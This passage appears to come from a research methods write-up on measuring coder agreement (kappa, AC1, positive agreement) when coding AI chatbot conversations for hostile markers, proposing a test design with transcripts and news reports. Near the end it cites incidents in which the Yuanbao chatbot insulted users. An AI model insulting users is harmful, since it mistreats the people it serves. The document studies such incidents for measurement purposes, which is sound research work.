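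Statisticians have known for decades that kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, attribute the best-known account of this effect to Feinstein and Cicchetti. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's own examples, raters agree on 85 percent of cases, but kappa is 0.70 when the two answers are about equally common and 0.32 when one dominates. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* also discusses kappa's strong dependence on how common the true condition is.

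Sources disagree about whether kappa's behaviour here is a flaw. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, treats it as a limitation and proposes another coefficient, AC1. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but for a yes-or-no label it calculates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of yes answers. For the rare marker in the table, chance agreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is 0.96. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 when one answer accounts for more than 60 percent of cases.

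A simulation by Tian and colleagues provides some support for AC1. Across 562,500 combinations of rater and case characteristics, AC1 had the smallest typical bias relative to their measure of "true" agreement, while kappa was usually too low. However, they defined true agreement so that it does not depend on how common a condition is, which favours coefficients that react less to rarity.

The best objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when coders ignore the text. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, note that it can be positive when annotators label at random. If two coders each say yes to a random 5 percent of reports, they will agree on about 90.5 percent of them. Kappa will be about 0, as it should be, but AC1 will be about 0.90.

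A low kappa can also reflect a real problem. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of biased language in news, two annotators looked for appeals to popularity in 50 articles. They agreed on 45, yet kappa was 0.23. One annotator marked three articles and the other marked four, so with five disagreements they can have had only one in common. *BAIT* attributes the low kappa to the rarity of these appeals, but the annotators hardly agreed on what counted as one.

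*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) similarly found that three models used as annotators often agreed on one category because they nearly always marked it false. The low kappa showed that they disagreed about which answers belonged in it. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) quotes a defence of kappa by Kraemer and colleagues, who say that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are very alike.

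For rare markers, positive agreement is the most useful addition to kappa. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains that agreement on negative cases otherwise dominates the result. The formula is

positive agreement = 2 × both yes / (2 × both yes + disagreements)

For the rare marker, when one coder says yes, the other agrees only 60 percent of the time (12 / 20). This matters when counting hostile conversations in a database.

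Researchers also shouldn't choose a verdict rule because it gives the highest kappa. If coders are again right 90 percent of the time, and 5 percent of conversations contain all four markers while the rest contain none, kappa would be 0.09 under "any one", 0.47 under "at least two", 0.55 under "persistence plus one other" and 0.64 under "all four". But under "all four", each coder would miss about a third of the real cases.

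### A test with transcripts and reports

A test of the codebook should use conversations that have both a complete transcript and independent news reports. One pair of coders would read only the transcripts, and another pair would read only the reports. Nobody should code both, because a coder who had seen the transcript would remember what the report left out. All four coders would first practise on other conversations, and would say whenever they recognised a case.

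Çetin and Danış calculated that they needed at least 108 patients to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an expected kappa of 0.80 from an acceptable 0.60. A similar number of conversations would be a reasonable target, although estimating kappa precisely would take several hundred. RealHarm's 68 conversations are enough for a pilot. For a larger study, researchers could ask journalists to write short articles from other transcripts, but journalists who knew about the study might write more carefully than usual.

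The sample also needs enough positive cases. The University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* recommends balancing positive and negative cases when planning a reliability study. Researchers could balance the sample for one marker at a time, and add a random sample of database records to show how the codebook performs when markers are rare. They should report the two samples separately.

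Some cases should be deliberately hard to code. In February 2026, Yuanbao insulted another user, who had asked for a New Year image and changed the prompt several times. TechNode (2026) describes this incident and mentions the January insults in the same short article. A hurried coder could combine the two and record a persistent stance, when the article describes recurrence.

A third pair of coders could read only a database's short description, to separate what journalists leave out from what editors leave out. OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026) says the chatbot insulted a user without provocation while helping with code. A coder who read only that could enter "potential" for hostility and "not determinable" for the other three markers.

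For each marker and each rule, the results should include the following, separately for transcripts and reports:

- the four counts behind the agreement figure, with raw and positive agreement
- kappa with its uncertainty interval
- the share of cases coded "not determinable", and agreement on the cases that both coders could judge

Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main coefficient before they see the results and to report a second one as a check. Çetin and Danış calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole patients, which kept each patient's ten answers together. Resampling whole conversations would likewise keep each conversation's four codes together.

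The two report coders could agree closely and still be wrong. To check their codes, the transcript coders would settle their own disagreements, and researchers would compare the two sets of codes. If a marker is "present" in the transcript but "not determinable" in the report, the report left out information and the coder handled the gap correctly. If the report code is "absent" instead, the codebook has produced an error that could be mistaken for a finding. A marker coded "present" in the report but "absent" in the transcript would suggest that journalists had merged conversations or left out a user's request.

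If coders disagree more on verdicts than on the individual codes, researchers can replace one coder's answers on a single marker, as Çetin and Danış did, and see how much the gap narrows. That would show which definition to rewrite. They should then test the revised wording on new conversations.
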